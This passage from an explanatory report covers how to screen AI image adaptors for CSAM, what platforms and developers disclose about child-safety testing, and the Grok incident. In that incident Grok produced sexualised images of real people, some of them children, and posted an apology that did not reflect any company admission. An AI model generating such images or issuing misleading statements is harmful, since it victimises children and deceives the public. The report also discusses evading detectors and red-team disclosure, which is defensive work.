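where H(0) is the activations without the adaptor and J describes how sensitive they are to each parameter. Changes that barely affect how the model works therefore barely affect the result. A classifier that reads the raw parameters gives such changes as much attention as any others and may learn irrelevant habits of the people who trained the adaptors.

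The method does not involve requesting CSAM or displaying a picture, which should make it much safer legally than prompting. But by the last steps the model holds a nearly finished picture in compressed form, which another program could decode. US federal law treats stored data that can be converted into an image as a visual depiction, so a platform should take legal advice before running the method and avoid keeping this data. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against searching for the most revealing noise samples because the search might lead to samples that would generate CSAM, and a court might see the search as showing intent to generate it.

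### Results on real CSAM adaptors

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested the method on adaptors that offenders had specialised for CSAM. Authorised organisations held these adaptors throughout, and the researchers never possessed them or generated anything illegal. For comparison, they took about 1,000 ordinary and adult adaptors from Civitai. They then trained classifiers to sort each base model's adaptors into ordinary, adult sexual content and CSAM.

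| Base model | CSAM adaptors caught | Lowest recall not ruled out | Noise samples | Ordinary adaptors wrongly flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 of 18 | 85% | 512 | Under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 of 34 | 92% | 512 | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 of 74 | 96% | 4 | 4.21% |

The third column uses the same 95% standard as the zero-failure bound. A classifier with a true recall of 85% would catch all 18 adaptors about 5% of the time (0.85^18 ≈ 0.05), so the classifier with a perfect score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 could still miss about one harmful adaptor in seven.

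Even these lower limits assume that the adaptors are independent examples. If one person made 20 of the 74 from the same collection of images, catching all 20 is weak evidence that the screening would catch someone else's. Outsiders can't check for this, because the researchers withheld the adaptors' names, where they came from and how they were verified. The researchers had good reason to withhold these details, which could help people find the files.

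The higher false positive rate for FLUX.1-dev may come partly from using only four noise samples, a limit the researchers attribute to computing and security constraints. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so an average of four is about 11 times noisier than an average of 512. But FLUX.1-dev also differs in design from the other two models, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

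The classifiers also labelled roughly 2% to 4% of the adult adaptors as CSAM (1.90% for FLUX.1-dev). Some of these labels may be correct, because someone who trained an "adult" adaptor may have included images of children. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend inspecting the flagged adaptors.

They describe their results as evidence that the classes are separable in their data, "rather than as a claim of near-perfect detection in deployment settings". That caution is justified because the ordinary adaptors came from Civitai, which bans photorealistic depictions of minors. The sample therefore probably included few of the hardest lawful cases, such as an adaptor for family portraits. Screening could produce more false alarms on a platform that hosts more of these.

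### Why raw parameters did worse

Classifiers that read the adaptors' parameters directly were much worse at finding CSAM. They separated CSAM adaptors from another class with AUROC scores between 0.68 and 0.87. AUROC is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen harmful adaptor as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An adaptor has so many parameters that a few dozen examples are not enough to show which ones matter.

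On the easier task of telling adult adaptors from ordinary ones, the raw-parameter classifier scored 0.920 and Gaussian probing scored 0.924 on adaptors from Civitai. The researchers then altered the test files in a simple way that did not change what the adaptors do. The raw-parameter score fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing scored 0.943. The raw-parameter classifier had apparently relied on differences in how people train adult and ordinary adaptors, which an offender could imitate.

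This matters for the CSAM results too, because the harmful and ordinary adaptors came from different places, so a classifier could score well by recognising the source rather than the content. The researchers tested for this by training 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adult adaptors on several datasets and checking whether each method could tell apart two datasets of the same kind. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev, Gaussian probing mostly could not, which suggests that it responds to content. For SDXL, it seemed to respond partly to content and partly to source. The perfect score on SDXL's 34 CSAM adaptors is therefore a little less trustworthy than the one on FLUX.1-dev's 74.

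### What to do with 4,300 flagged files

Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads are harmful. A classifier with full recall and a false positive rate of 4.21% would flag all 100, along with about 4,200 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 2.3% of the flagged uploads would be harmful.

| False positive rate | Files flagged | Share of flagged files that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 4.21% | 4,306 | 2.3% |
| 1% | 1,099 | 9.1% |
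| 0.1% | 200 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 110 | 91% |

On a platform that received 100,000 uploads a month, screening would still cut the number of files that people have to examine by a factor of 23, to 4,306. If each review took 15 minutes, that would take about 1,100 hours a month, or about seven full-time staff. A large company could afford to employ them, but a volunteer project could not.

The reviewers cannot generate an image to settle a case, so they have to work from the description, the sample pictures, users' comments and the uploader's other files. Some of the sample pictures may themselves be CSAM. The platform could keep a flagged adaptor private until someone has reviewed it, which would mean a short delay for most uploaders. It should wait for that review before deleting the file, banning the uploader or reporting anyone because of the flag. If reviewers still have strong suspicions,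 they need to pass the case to a hotline or the police.

Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce false alarms, but the classifier could also miss harmful adaptors. With only 18 to 74 known examples for each base model, a platform could not accurately measure how many it would miss. A second automatic test may be a better way to reduce reviewers' work. If it cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept every harmful file, reviewers would have about 520 files to examine, 19% of them harmful.

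### Reading an adaptor's strongest change

AISI's method could serve as that second test. Like the weaker classifiers, it reads the parameters directly, but it keeps only the part most likely to reflect what the adaptor has learned. It works without running the model or using specialised processors.

An adaptor adds a table of changes, ΔW, to the parameters in a layer. In the simplest case, Africa and colleagues describe its effect on an input x as

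ΔW x = γ (aᵀx) w.

Here a is the cue that activates the change, aᵀx measures how strongly the input contains that cue, w is what the adaptor then adds to the layer's output, and γ is the overall strength. A standard calculation recovers the direction of w whatever the values of γ and a. The method repeats this for many layers, joins the results and gives them to a classifier.

Africa and colleagues tested the idea only on lawful adaptors. On 300 adaptors trained on synthetic faces, their classifier distinguished children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993, against 0.967 for Gaussian probing. On a broader test with seven kinds of subject, Gaussian probing was slightly better (0.986 against 0.976), and a combination of the two reached at least 0.993. The methods therefore seem to make partly different mistakes, which makes one useful as a second test for the other. The comparison also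 provides some independent evidence for Gaussian probing, which other researchers developed.

The age classifier did not confidently assign an age group to any of 627 adaptors for unrelated subjects. By the zero-failure bound, its true error rate on such adaptors could still be as high as about 0.5%, or nearly 500 in 100,000 uploads. It also recognised many adaptors designed to hide what they had learned, with an AUROC of 0.96 for those that depicted children.

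A classifier that detects adaptors for depicting children would probably also flag a harmless one made to illustrate school books, so the platform would need another test for sexual content. Because each adaptor in the study taught the model a single subject, it is unclear how well the method would recognise one that combines children with sexual content.

A major advantage of using lawful adaptors is that researchers can train them as soon as a base model comes out. Gaussian probing, as Suriyakumar and colleagues used it, needs examples of CSAM adaptors for each base model. Researchers have to find dozens of them before they can train the classifier, and by then offenders are already using the new model. This delay currently affects a minority of uploads, since the three model families in the CSAM test account for about 91% of the adaptors in AISI's survey whose base model was known, but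 that share will fall as people move to newer models.

Offenders can read this research too, so Africa and colleagues withheld two moderately effective ways of evading their method, and Suriyakumar and colleagues ask anyone who finds a weakness in theirs to report it privately. Platforms should also keep their trained classifiers secret, because someone with a copy could repeatedly alter an adaptor until it passed.

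### What screening leaves out

Suriyakumar and colleagues try to determine only whether someone trained an adaptor directly on CSAM, so an adaptor can pass their test and still help an offender.

Two adaptors that are harmless separately may be dangerous when combined. A platform can check each file when someone uploads it, but not how users later combine the files on their own computers. Merged models raise the same problem.

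An adaptor that reproduces a particular child's face may also pass this screening, because its maker may have trained it only on ordinary photographs. Platforms therefore need a separate rule against adaptors that reproduce real children's faces, and probably a separate test to enforce it.

Both methods test for what an adaptor has added, so neither measures what the base model could already produce without one. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether a similar test could work for a base model. Such a test would have far fewer training examples, because base models are much rarer than adaptors.

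Screening by platforms also does not cover files that offenders exchange on forums or in private messages. Africa and colleagues suggest that their method could identify harmful adaptors among these files, which have no descriptions. Police might use it to decide which files on a seized computer to examine first.

### What the law asks of hosting platforms

Australia has written duties for "model distribution platforms" into its online safety rules, which took effect in December 2024. eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) contains letters from 2025 in which eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, set out these duties to GitHub, a platform for sharing computer code. A platform must:

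- require uploaders to have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk of their models generating child sexual exploitation material
- take appropriate action when it learns that someone has used a model to make such material
- investigate complaints promptly and tell the person who complained what it found

GitHub replied that it was not a model distribution platform, partly because it blocks ordinary files larger than 100 mebibytes and whole models are usually much bigger. eSafety answered that distributing models need only be one of a platform's purposes, and that GitHub allows it even if the service is poorly suited to the task. GitHub's argument about size is especially weak for adaptors, which may be only a few megabytes.

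GitHub also objected that it could not detect the misuse of models it does not run. This is true of what people do after downloading a file, but both screening methods work on the file itself, so a platform can learn something useful about a model without monitoring its use.

eSafety was also concerned about near copies. It told GitHub that although the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 might be gone, "the same or substantially the same model" was still available. A fingerprint list would not reliably find such a model.

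According to Cyber Daily, Hugging Face changed its terms after eSafety raised concerns, and now requires all account holders to reduce the risk of people misusing their models to make child sexual exploitation material. The rule won't stop someone who has trained an adaptor on CSAM from signing up, but it gives the platform clear grounds for removing models from both careless and malicious uploaders.

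None of the duties in eSafety's letters requires a platform to test a model before publishing it. Civitai did not test models before publication in the year to April 2025, and it cited a lack of automated technology as one obstacle to checking the models it already hosted. Gaussian probing weakens that excuse. But a duty that begins when a platform learns of a harmful model gives it a reason not to look, because each flagged file could create an obligation to act. Regulators could remove that incentive by requiring large platforms to screen every adaptor before publication. They would need to set a deadline for reviewing flagged files, so that lawful uploads are not held indefinitely, and to accept that a flag from a classifier with thousands of false alarms does not by itself mean a platform "knows" a file is harmful.

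## Decide what to publish about the safeguards

After testing its safeguards, a developer has to decide how much to publish about what it learned. Most makers of image and video generators have published very little.

### An audit of 14 generators

Kale and colleagues reviewed the public model and system cards of 14 widely used image and video generators, chosen from popular rankings. They recorded whether each card reported any evaluation concerning children, explicit sexual content in general, or CSAM.

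| Generator | Public card | Children | Explicit content | CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, Sora 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DALL-E 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image | Yes | No | No | No |
| Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma | No | – | – | – |

Nine of the 14 generators had a card. Only the two Sora cards had dedicated sections on child safety and CSAM. OpenAI, which made both Sora models and DALL-E 3, was the only company in the sample that had reported a relevant evaluation in a card.

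Kale and colleagues stress that missing documentation does not prove missing safeguards. Google's cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, for example, covered none of the three subjects, but Google says it tests every model for child safety before public release, as far as the law allows. A company can also write a long section about safeguards that work badly.

Publishing nothing about safeguards still causes problems for companies that build on someone else's model. Mistral AI, a French developer, relies on Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX.1, to generate images for its users. In their 2025 progress report, Portnoff and Simpson noted that Mistral had not yet confirmed what Black Forest Labs does to limit its models' ability to produce CSAM. A section in the FLUX.1 model card could have given this information to Mistral and to thousands of smaller customers who are less likely to get an answer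 by asking.

### What companies have published since

Runway, one of the five companies without a card, published a statement on child safety in May 2026. McDowell writes that the company uses hash matching, classifiers and a language model to keep sexual content showing children or adults out of its training data. Runway also scans everything users upload, has people review what its systems flag, and bans offenders permanently. It sent 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025.

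This is a clear account of which safeguards exist, and more than Runway had disclosed in a card. But it doesn't give the number of tests, their results, the definition of a failure or the identity of the testers. It also doesn't separate the 516 reports into those about CSAM that users uploaded and those about CSAM that Runway's models generated. The reports would be evidence of good detection if they all concerned uploads, but they would also be evidence of a serious weakness in the model if many concerned generated images.

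OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their chatbots. OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model improves on the previous one on risks to users under 18, but gives no failure rate for ordinary use. Anthropic admits in its card for Claude Fable 5 that child safety has room for improvement. This is more useful to customers than another high score because it identifies something they should test.

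OpenAI's most recent figures are for a new CSAM detection tool, which it announced in November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, along with practical resources for developers. OpenAI estimated that the tool would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing one while finding about as many abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

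If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, the new one would flag 520. If both sets contained the same number of abusive images, a flag from the new tool would be 1.92 times as likely to be right (1,000 ÷ 520), which fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. But the ratio would be about the same whether the share of correct flags rose from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 87%. These comparisons also don't show how much abuse both tools miss.

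Three early partners gave absolute figures, each for something different:

- Reviewers at fal, which hosts AI models, confirmed 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.
- At invideo AI, which makes video software, one flagged case in four led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the tool detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

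The first figure (72%) is a precision, and the third (90%) is a recall. The second (25%) depends partly on how strict invideo AI is about banning people. The three figures are therefore not comparable scores for the same detector.

Companies also publish policy documents that can look like disclosures. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen American child-protection frameworks, with feedback from NCMEC, Thorn and two state attorneys general. Such proposals may be good, but they don't show how well a company's own products work.

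### The Safety by Design commitments

The most organised attempt to make companies disclose more is Safety by Design, which Thorn launched with All Tech Is Human in April 2024. Its nine principles cover how companies develop, release and maintain models. Eleven companies have signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI.

None of the companies behind the five generators without a card was among them. A voluntary scheme may therefore be missing the companies that disclose least. Runway says its approach closely follows the principles, but it is not one of the eleven.

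The principles, as reproduced in Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, say only that signatories will "endeavor" to provide information about their models in model cards, including a child-safety section. Stability AI separately made a firmer promise to include such a section in its cards and to publish a transparency report every year from 2025.

All the signatories also agreed to share their progress regularly. According to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended reporting every three months, but some companies would agree only to annual reports. Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke, three of the smaller signatories, chose to report quarterly.

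The first annual report covers April 2024 to April 2025. Companies could answer a survey, point to transparency reports they had already published, or do both. Portnoff and Simpson sometimes followed up with an interview, but Thorn did not verify the answers or audit the companies.

They also compared companies' actions with their promises, but only for companies that agreed to this. The report lists unmet commitments for just four companies: Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral. It contains no such assessment of the other seven, which include Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the list doesn't show that the four were behind the others or that the others had done everything they promised.

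Thorn also has a commercial relationship with some of the companies it reports on. OpenAI uses Thorn's CSAM classifier and hash-matching service, and Mistral previously used the hash-matching service. This is another reason not to treat the report as an independent audit, though it doesn't make the report unreliable, since Thorn is open about the data being self-reported.

### What the progress figures measure

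| Company | What it reported | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tested 100% of its models; found 859 instances of CSAM in users' inputs | Number of tests and share failed |
| Google | Wrote more than 19,000 hostile prompts and assessed over 700,000 answers in 2024 | Share of answers that were unacceptable |
| Meta | Called its testing "highly effective" | Any figure that supports this |
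| Mistral AI | Audited 100% of its training datasets; found no CSAM in users' inputs | Accuracy of its classifiers, which it chose not to disclose |
| Civitai | Detected 338,292 abusive prompts and 191 AI-generated CSAM outputs | Total number of prompts, and how many abusive ones it missed |

A figure of 100% needs particular care. Mistral's is the share of its datasets that it filtered for nudity and other adult content. Portnoff and Simpson point out that CSAM can have features that such a filter misses, and that sexualised images of children need not involve nudity. Mistral may therefore have filtered every dataset and still left harmful images in all of them.

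Reports of finding no CSAM can be just as misleading. Metaphysic found none in its training data, which is plausible because its data comes from film studios and people review every item. Mistral also reported finding none, but that is harder to interpret without knowing how well its detectors work. Google reported that it found CSAM while preparing training data in 2025 and sent it to NCMEC. This is much better evidence that the company is looking than a report of zero would be, even though it sounds worse.

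A failure rate calculated from Civitai's figures is almost meaningless, because both numbers could be far too low. Dividing the 191 illegal images Civitai found by the 338,292 abusive prompts its filter recognised gives about 0.06%, or one image for every 1,770 prompts. The 338,292 leaves out the prompts that matter most, which are those the filter failed to recognise. Civitai found the 191 images with output detectors that it says are 75% to 80% accurate, so it may have missed others.

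Better detection can also look like more abuse. Invoke had detected 73 abusive prompts by October 2024 and 2,822 by January 2025, according to the quarterly reports summarised in Thorn (2025). Between the two reports, Invoke replaced an outside company's monitoring tool with its own. Abuse may have increased as well, but much of the 39-fold rise in three months probably came from the new tool.

The reports are not entirely consistent either. In October 2024 Civitai said it had prevented more than 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making CSAM. The annual report gives a total of 380 since Civitai joined, although a running total cannot fall. Civitai may have changed how it counts, in which case a short note would have explained the discrepancy.

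In a blog post summarising the first year, Thorn lists hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts and millions of warning messages, and argues that Safety by Design is effective when companies apply it rigorously. The figures show that companies did a lot of work, but not how much abuse that work prevented, because nobody knows how many attempts succeeded or what the companies would have done without the commitments.

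The summary is more persuasive about missing safeguards, because companies had little reason to volunteer these gaps. It says that open-source releases have almost no reliable way to mark the origin of their images, and that developers have no meaningful measures to stop people from using AI agents to automate sextortion.

There does not appear to be a second annual report covering April 2025 to April 2026. Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026), published in August, describes new research and detection tools but does not mention one. Thorn has said that annual reporting is for companies that "choose to participate", so a company can stop reporting quietly. Two years of figures collected in the same way would be much more useful than one, because readers could see whether a company had fixed the gaps it admitted to.

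Thorn intended the reports to work alongside technical standards that outsiders could audit companies against. Thorn (2025) argued that such standards would create consistent practices across companies when it announced the protocol it wrote with the UK AI Security Institute. In September 2025, a working group of IEEE, an engineering organisation that sets technical standards, voted to put a draft standard based on Safety by Design to a ballot.

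### How openness can help offenders

Published detail helps everyone who needs to judge a system. A school can compare two chatbots, a regulator can decide which company to investigate, and a researcher can find a flaw in a test. Kale and colleagues add that filling in a card gives developers a chance to examine their own safeguards.

But offenders can use the same model cards that help schools compare safeguards to find the weakest systems. Civitai gave this as a reason for not yet having a child-safety section in its model cards. It was considering asking uploaders to confirm that they had cleaned their training data, but worried that offenders would use the answers to find models without proper safeguards.

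How serious this is depends on what offenders already know. People on dark-web forums tell each other which models are too heavily censored and share ones that work. Portnoff and Simpson name the base model that offenders on such forums used most as of November 2024. Naming it seems right, because offenders there already knew about it and hosting platforms needed a reason to act. Publishing a method that offenders have not yet discovered would be very different.

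A public ranking, however, would reach people who have never visited a forum, such as a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate. The teenager might learn exactly where to go from a list of the weakest image services, though an experienced offender would learn little from it. Developers should therefore judge a disclosure by what a beginner could learn from it as well as what an expert could.

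Some disclosures make abuse less likely. OpenAI has announced that when someone tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT will show a warning, remove the conversation and pause the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. Since offenders worry about companies tracing them, publicizing these measures may deter some of them.

Companies also have selfish reasons to keep quiet. A published failure can embarrass them or count against them in court, and a company that discloses its problems can look worse than one that says nothing. Civitai and Invoke were the only companies in the annual report to give a total for abusive prompts, and Civitai accounted for 99% of their combined total. Larger companies may have received far more but gave no number. A company that withholds information because it might help offenders should be able to explain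 how they would use it.

For most details, the answer is fairly clear:

| Detail | Use to outsiders | Use to offenders | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests, who ran them, what counted as failure | High | Almost none | Publish |
| Overall failure rate | Moderate | Low, though it helps them compare services | Publish |
| Failure rate for each language and format | High | High until the developer repairs the weakness | Publish the worst rate now and name the weak spot after the repair |
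| Test prompts and methods that worked | High for anyone repeating the test | Very high | Give to vetted bodies |
| Filter settings and copies of classifiers | Low for most readers | Very high | Give to vetted bodies only if they need them |

The third row is the hardest to decide. If a chatbot refuses 99% of harmful requests overall but only 60% in one language, publishing only the average hides the weakness, but naming the language tells offenders where to find it. The developer can instead report that the lowest refusal rate for any combination of language and format was 60%, without naming the combination. Offenders would learn that a weakness exists but would still have to find it, and customers would know to ask about the languages they use.

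Delaying publication until after a repair doesn't work for open-weight models, because people can keep using the old files. A detailed account of a weakness would remain useful to offenders for as long as those files circulate. But people who build on an open-weight model depend more on its documentation, since they have to add the filters themselves. The developer should tell them which safeguards they need to add, without explaining how to exploit a model that lacks those safeguards.

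### Publish the results but not the methods

A developer can compromise by publishing scores and keeping the tests secret. This protects the prompts with little burden on the developer, but readers can't learn much from the scores if they don't know how hard the test was.

A developer can describe how difficult a test was without publishing any of its contents or telling offenders what to type. It can report how many requests it sent, how many of those came from real incidents, which broad kinds of misuse and how many languages they covered, and how long specialists spent trying to beat the safeguards.

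Secrecy also lets a company run several tests and publish only the most flattering result. To guard against this, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of its test file before running the test. The hash reveals nothing useful about the file's contents, but an auditor who later saw the file could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. The company would also need to report a result for every hash it published, because otherwise it could publish hashes of ten test files and report on only one.

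Even well-described results are hard to compare when each company writes its own test. Shared, lawful tests would help, as CAREBench does for text. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* commits $2 million to a scientific network whose work includes developing tools to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children. But once a shared test is public, developers can train their models to pass it, so part of it should stay secret and change regularly.

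### Give the full detail to vetted bodies

The other middle course is to show everything to a few trusted organisations, such as a hotline, a regulator or a government institute. They could read the prompts, check how the developer defined a failure and learn about weaknesses it has not yet fixed. Kale and colleagues want governments to create secure ways for vetted institutions to evaluate whether models can produce CSAM. They warn that this would need carefully limited rules to prevent leaks and misuse.

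If one body collected test methods from ten companies, a leak would be worse than an ordinary disclosure because it would reveal how to defeat the safeguards of all ten. The body could reduce this risk by examining the files on each company's own systems and taking away only its conclusions.

Earning public trust is harder. If a vetted body says only that it has reviewed the evidence, everyone else has to trust the body as well as the company. The body should publish a short opinion in its own words that states which claims the evidence supports, which it does not, and what the body could not see. It should also disclose whether the company paid for the review and whether it could stop publication.

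This approach would also be slow, since few organisations have both technical and child-safety expertise. A start-up releasing its first image model might wait months for a review, while a larger competitor with an established relationship with a reviewer got one in days.

The two approaches work best together. The developer publishes the results and enough information to judge how hard the tests were, and gives the rest to a vetted body, which says whether the public version is fair. Outsiders can then investigate whether the product behaves as the developer claims.

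### Disclosure as a condition of release

A developer can disclose that its model has no safeguards against CSAM and release it anyway. As Kale and colleagues point out, disclosure is effective only if release depends on having the safeguards.

Refusing to host models with inadequate answers could also address Civitai's worry that offenders would search published answers for the worst ones, because the platform would not host those models. Civitai has considered using the answers this way. Some uploaders would lie, and rejected models could appear elsewhere, so the platform would still need to screen files.

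Governments could require disclosure too. Kale and colleagues recommend making developers say whether they filtered their training data for CSAM. Thorn says it helped persuade the EU to add a measure to its code of practice for general-purpose AI that has companies document how they remove CSAM from training data. A regulator could ask to see that documentation even if companies don't publish it.

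Any such rule has to be specific enough to prevent empty answers without requiring methods that will soon be out of date. Kale and colleagues describe this tension but don't resolve it. A reasonable compromise would be for the law to set the questions and let developers choose the methods. Questions such as how many tests a developer ran and what counted as a failure will still be useful when today's image generators are obsolete.

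### A model disclosure

The ten answers below are for Heron 2, an invented image generator available only through its developer's service. All the figures are also invented, and the upper bounds use the 95% standard for tests without failures.

| Item | Disclosure for Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| 1. Product covered | The Heron 2 service as released on 3 March 2026, including its app and developer access. This disclosure does not cover Heron 2 Mini. |
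| 2. Definition of failure | A sexual image of anyone who appears to be under 18, or whose age reviewers cannot agree on. In proxy tests, any sexual image of an adult. |
| 3. Training data | 900 million pictures. Hash lists from two hotlines matched 41, which we removed and reported. Our filter for adult sexual content missed 4% of a labelled sample of 5,000 such pictures. |
| 4. Testers | Eight employees and five outside child-safety specialists, whom we paid. The specialists had 400 hours and the same access as customers. |
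| 5. Accidental failures | No failures in 30,000 varied, innocent requests for pictures that include children. Upper bound: 0.01%. |
| 6. Deliberate abuse | We tried 20 known methods in proxy tests. Three worked, the best of them 4.1% of the time. After repairs, 1,000 new attempts with each of the 20 methods all failed. Upper bound for every method: 0.6%. The specialists found one new method after 52 hours, and we have since blocked it. |
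| 7. Output filter | A hotline measured 92% recall on 5,000 CSAM images, none of them made with Heron 2. The false positive rate was 0.1% on 100,000 lawful images. |
| 8. Lawful requests blocked | 0.2% overall, but 2.9% of 2,000 requests written by doctors, teachers and child-protection workers. |
| 9. First six months of use | 60 million requests, of which we blocked 150,000. From a reviewed sample, we estimate that 30,000 of these sought CSAM. We sent NCMEC 212 reports: 205 about uploads and seven about images Heron 2 generated. Half of all repairs took less than 31 hours; the slowest took nine days. |
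| 10. What we withhold | Prompts, methods, filter settings and the name of one language in which the safeguards are weaker. A government institute has seen all of these and published its opinion. We will update this page in March 2027, or sooner if we change the model. |

Most of these answers would fit on two pages, and none explains how to make Heron 2 fail. The totals also let readers check one answer against another, which they couldn't do if the developer had published only the number of blocked requests. According to item 9, the service blocked 150,000 requests, about 120,000 of them lawful. Those 120,000 are 0.2% of 60 million, which agrees with item 8.

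The report of seven generated images in item 9 is among the most useful facts on the page, because it shows that the safeguards have failed in practice and that the developer noticed. A cautious lawyer would probably want to remove it. It does not give a failure rate, since there may be other images the developer never found. Item 7 is a reason to suspect there are, because the filter missed 8% of the hotline's images and could miss a larger share of those Heron 2 generates.

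A developer of an open-weight model would need to answer items 6 and 9 differently. It should report what happened when testers removed the filters and fine-tuned the model, and admit that it cannot count misuse on other people's computers. The developer of a chatbot that children use should also report the share of children at each age whom its age predictor misses, and give results for whole conversations as well as single answers.

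Anyone who trained an adaptor can say which pictures they used and whether any showed children, including hobbyists, who cannot hire specialists or measure a filter's recall. A platform can refuse to host the adaptor until they disclose this.

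## Check what developers say about their safeguards

Outsiders can check a developer's claims in six main ways. The methods further down this table usually produce stronger evidence, but fewer people can use them.

| Method | Who can use it | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the company's documents | Anyone | Public documents | Finds gaps and contradictions but not the truth behind them |
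| Test or observe the public product | Journalists, researchers, charities | An ordinary account | Testers can't lawfully ask for CSAM or see why a request failed |
| Red-team under contract | Specialists the developer hires | Often a version not yet released | The developer usually decides what to test and publish |
| Audit from inside | Auditors the developer admits | Records, staff, filters and test data | The developer can refuse |
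| Demand information by law | Regulators | Legal powers | Slow, and the answers often stay secret |
| Obtain evidence in a lawsuit | The parties to the case | Court rules or a judge's order | A settlement can end the case before anyone else sees the evidence |

The best-documented recent case concerns Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into its social network, X. The case involved most of these methods.

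### What X and xAI had said about Grok

xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited sexualising children, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). X also had to assess the risks of its service every year under the EU's Digital Services Act. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual reports and found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". When X wrote about protecting minors, it mostly meant checking users' ages.

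Anyone comparing the reports with the product could have noticed that Grok was missing from the reports. Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok whether it is part of X or a related system, though X might answer that it is a separate service. The comparison could not show how Grok would behave, and there was little else to compare because xAI had published no model card for its image generator.

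### What users could produce

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to undress people in real photographs or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Some of the people were children, and Grok posted the results publicly. Requests surged after Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from that date, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

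Two statements that looked like company admissions appeared under Grok's name. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes a Grok post about "lapses in safeguards" and urgent repairs. *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (Ars Technica, 2026) points out that Grok generated a widely shared apology for a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request, while xAI itself stayed silent. A chatbot can write a convincing apology for something that never happened, so such text is not evidence of what a company knows or is repairing, and journalists should not report it as the company's position.

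### How outsiders measured it

Three groups measured Grok's output separately. *Grok Unleashed* reports Bouchaud's measurements for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. The other two groups were the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online hate.

| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
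| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | People in minimal clothing | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear or underwear |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Children | 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger | No estimate | 101 sexualised images (0.5%) |

The shares differ mainly because the groups counted different things. The 2% and 0.5% figures are also compatible, because AI Forensics included 18-year-olds and apparently did not require the person to be in minimal clothing. All three groups found sexualised or barely clothed people in a very large share of the images, and this shared finding is more convincing than any single percentage.

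None of the groups had to prompt Grok for an illegal image, because its responses to other people's requests were already public. This removed the usual legal obstacle to testing, although researchers who collect those responses may still end up possessing illegal images.

CCDH estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. It took the share in its sample and applied it to all the images Grok had posted, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives as 4.6 million:

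101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000.

With 101 images in the sample, sampling error alone gives the estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age could matter more. CCDH used AI to help classify the images, and if the classifier mistook many young adults for children, the total would be too high regardless of sample size.

The 101 images CCDH found are serious, but Vergnolle overstates the finding by writing that users generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. That number is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and CCDH's definition included images of a child in a bikini, which are not CSAM in every country.

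Public posts also don't show what people made in private. According to Indicator, the IWF found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Outsiders could not randomly sample that app's output, so they could not estimate how common such images were.

### What the company changed, and what retests found

Around 9 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. The separate app still let people make images without paying, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. AI Forensics (2026) concluded that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

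On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also promised further restrictions in places where such images are illegal, without naming them.

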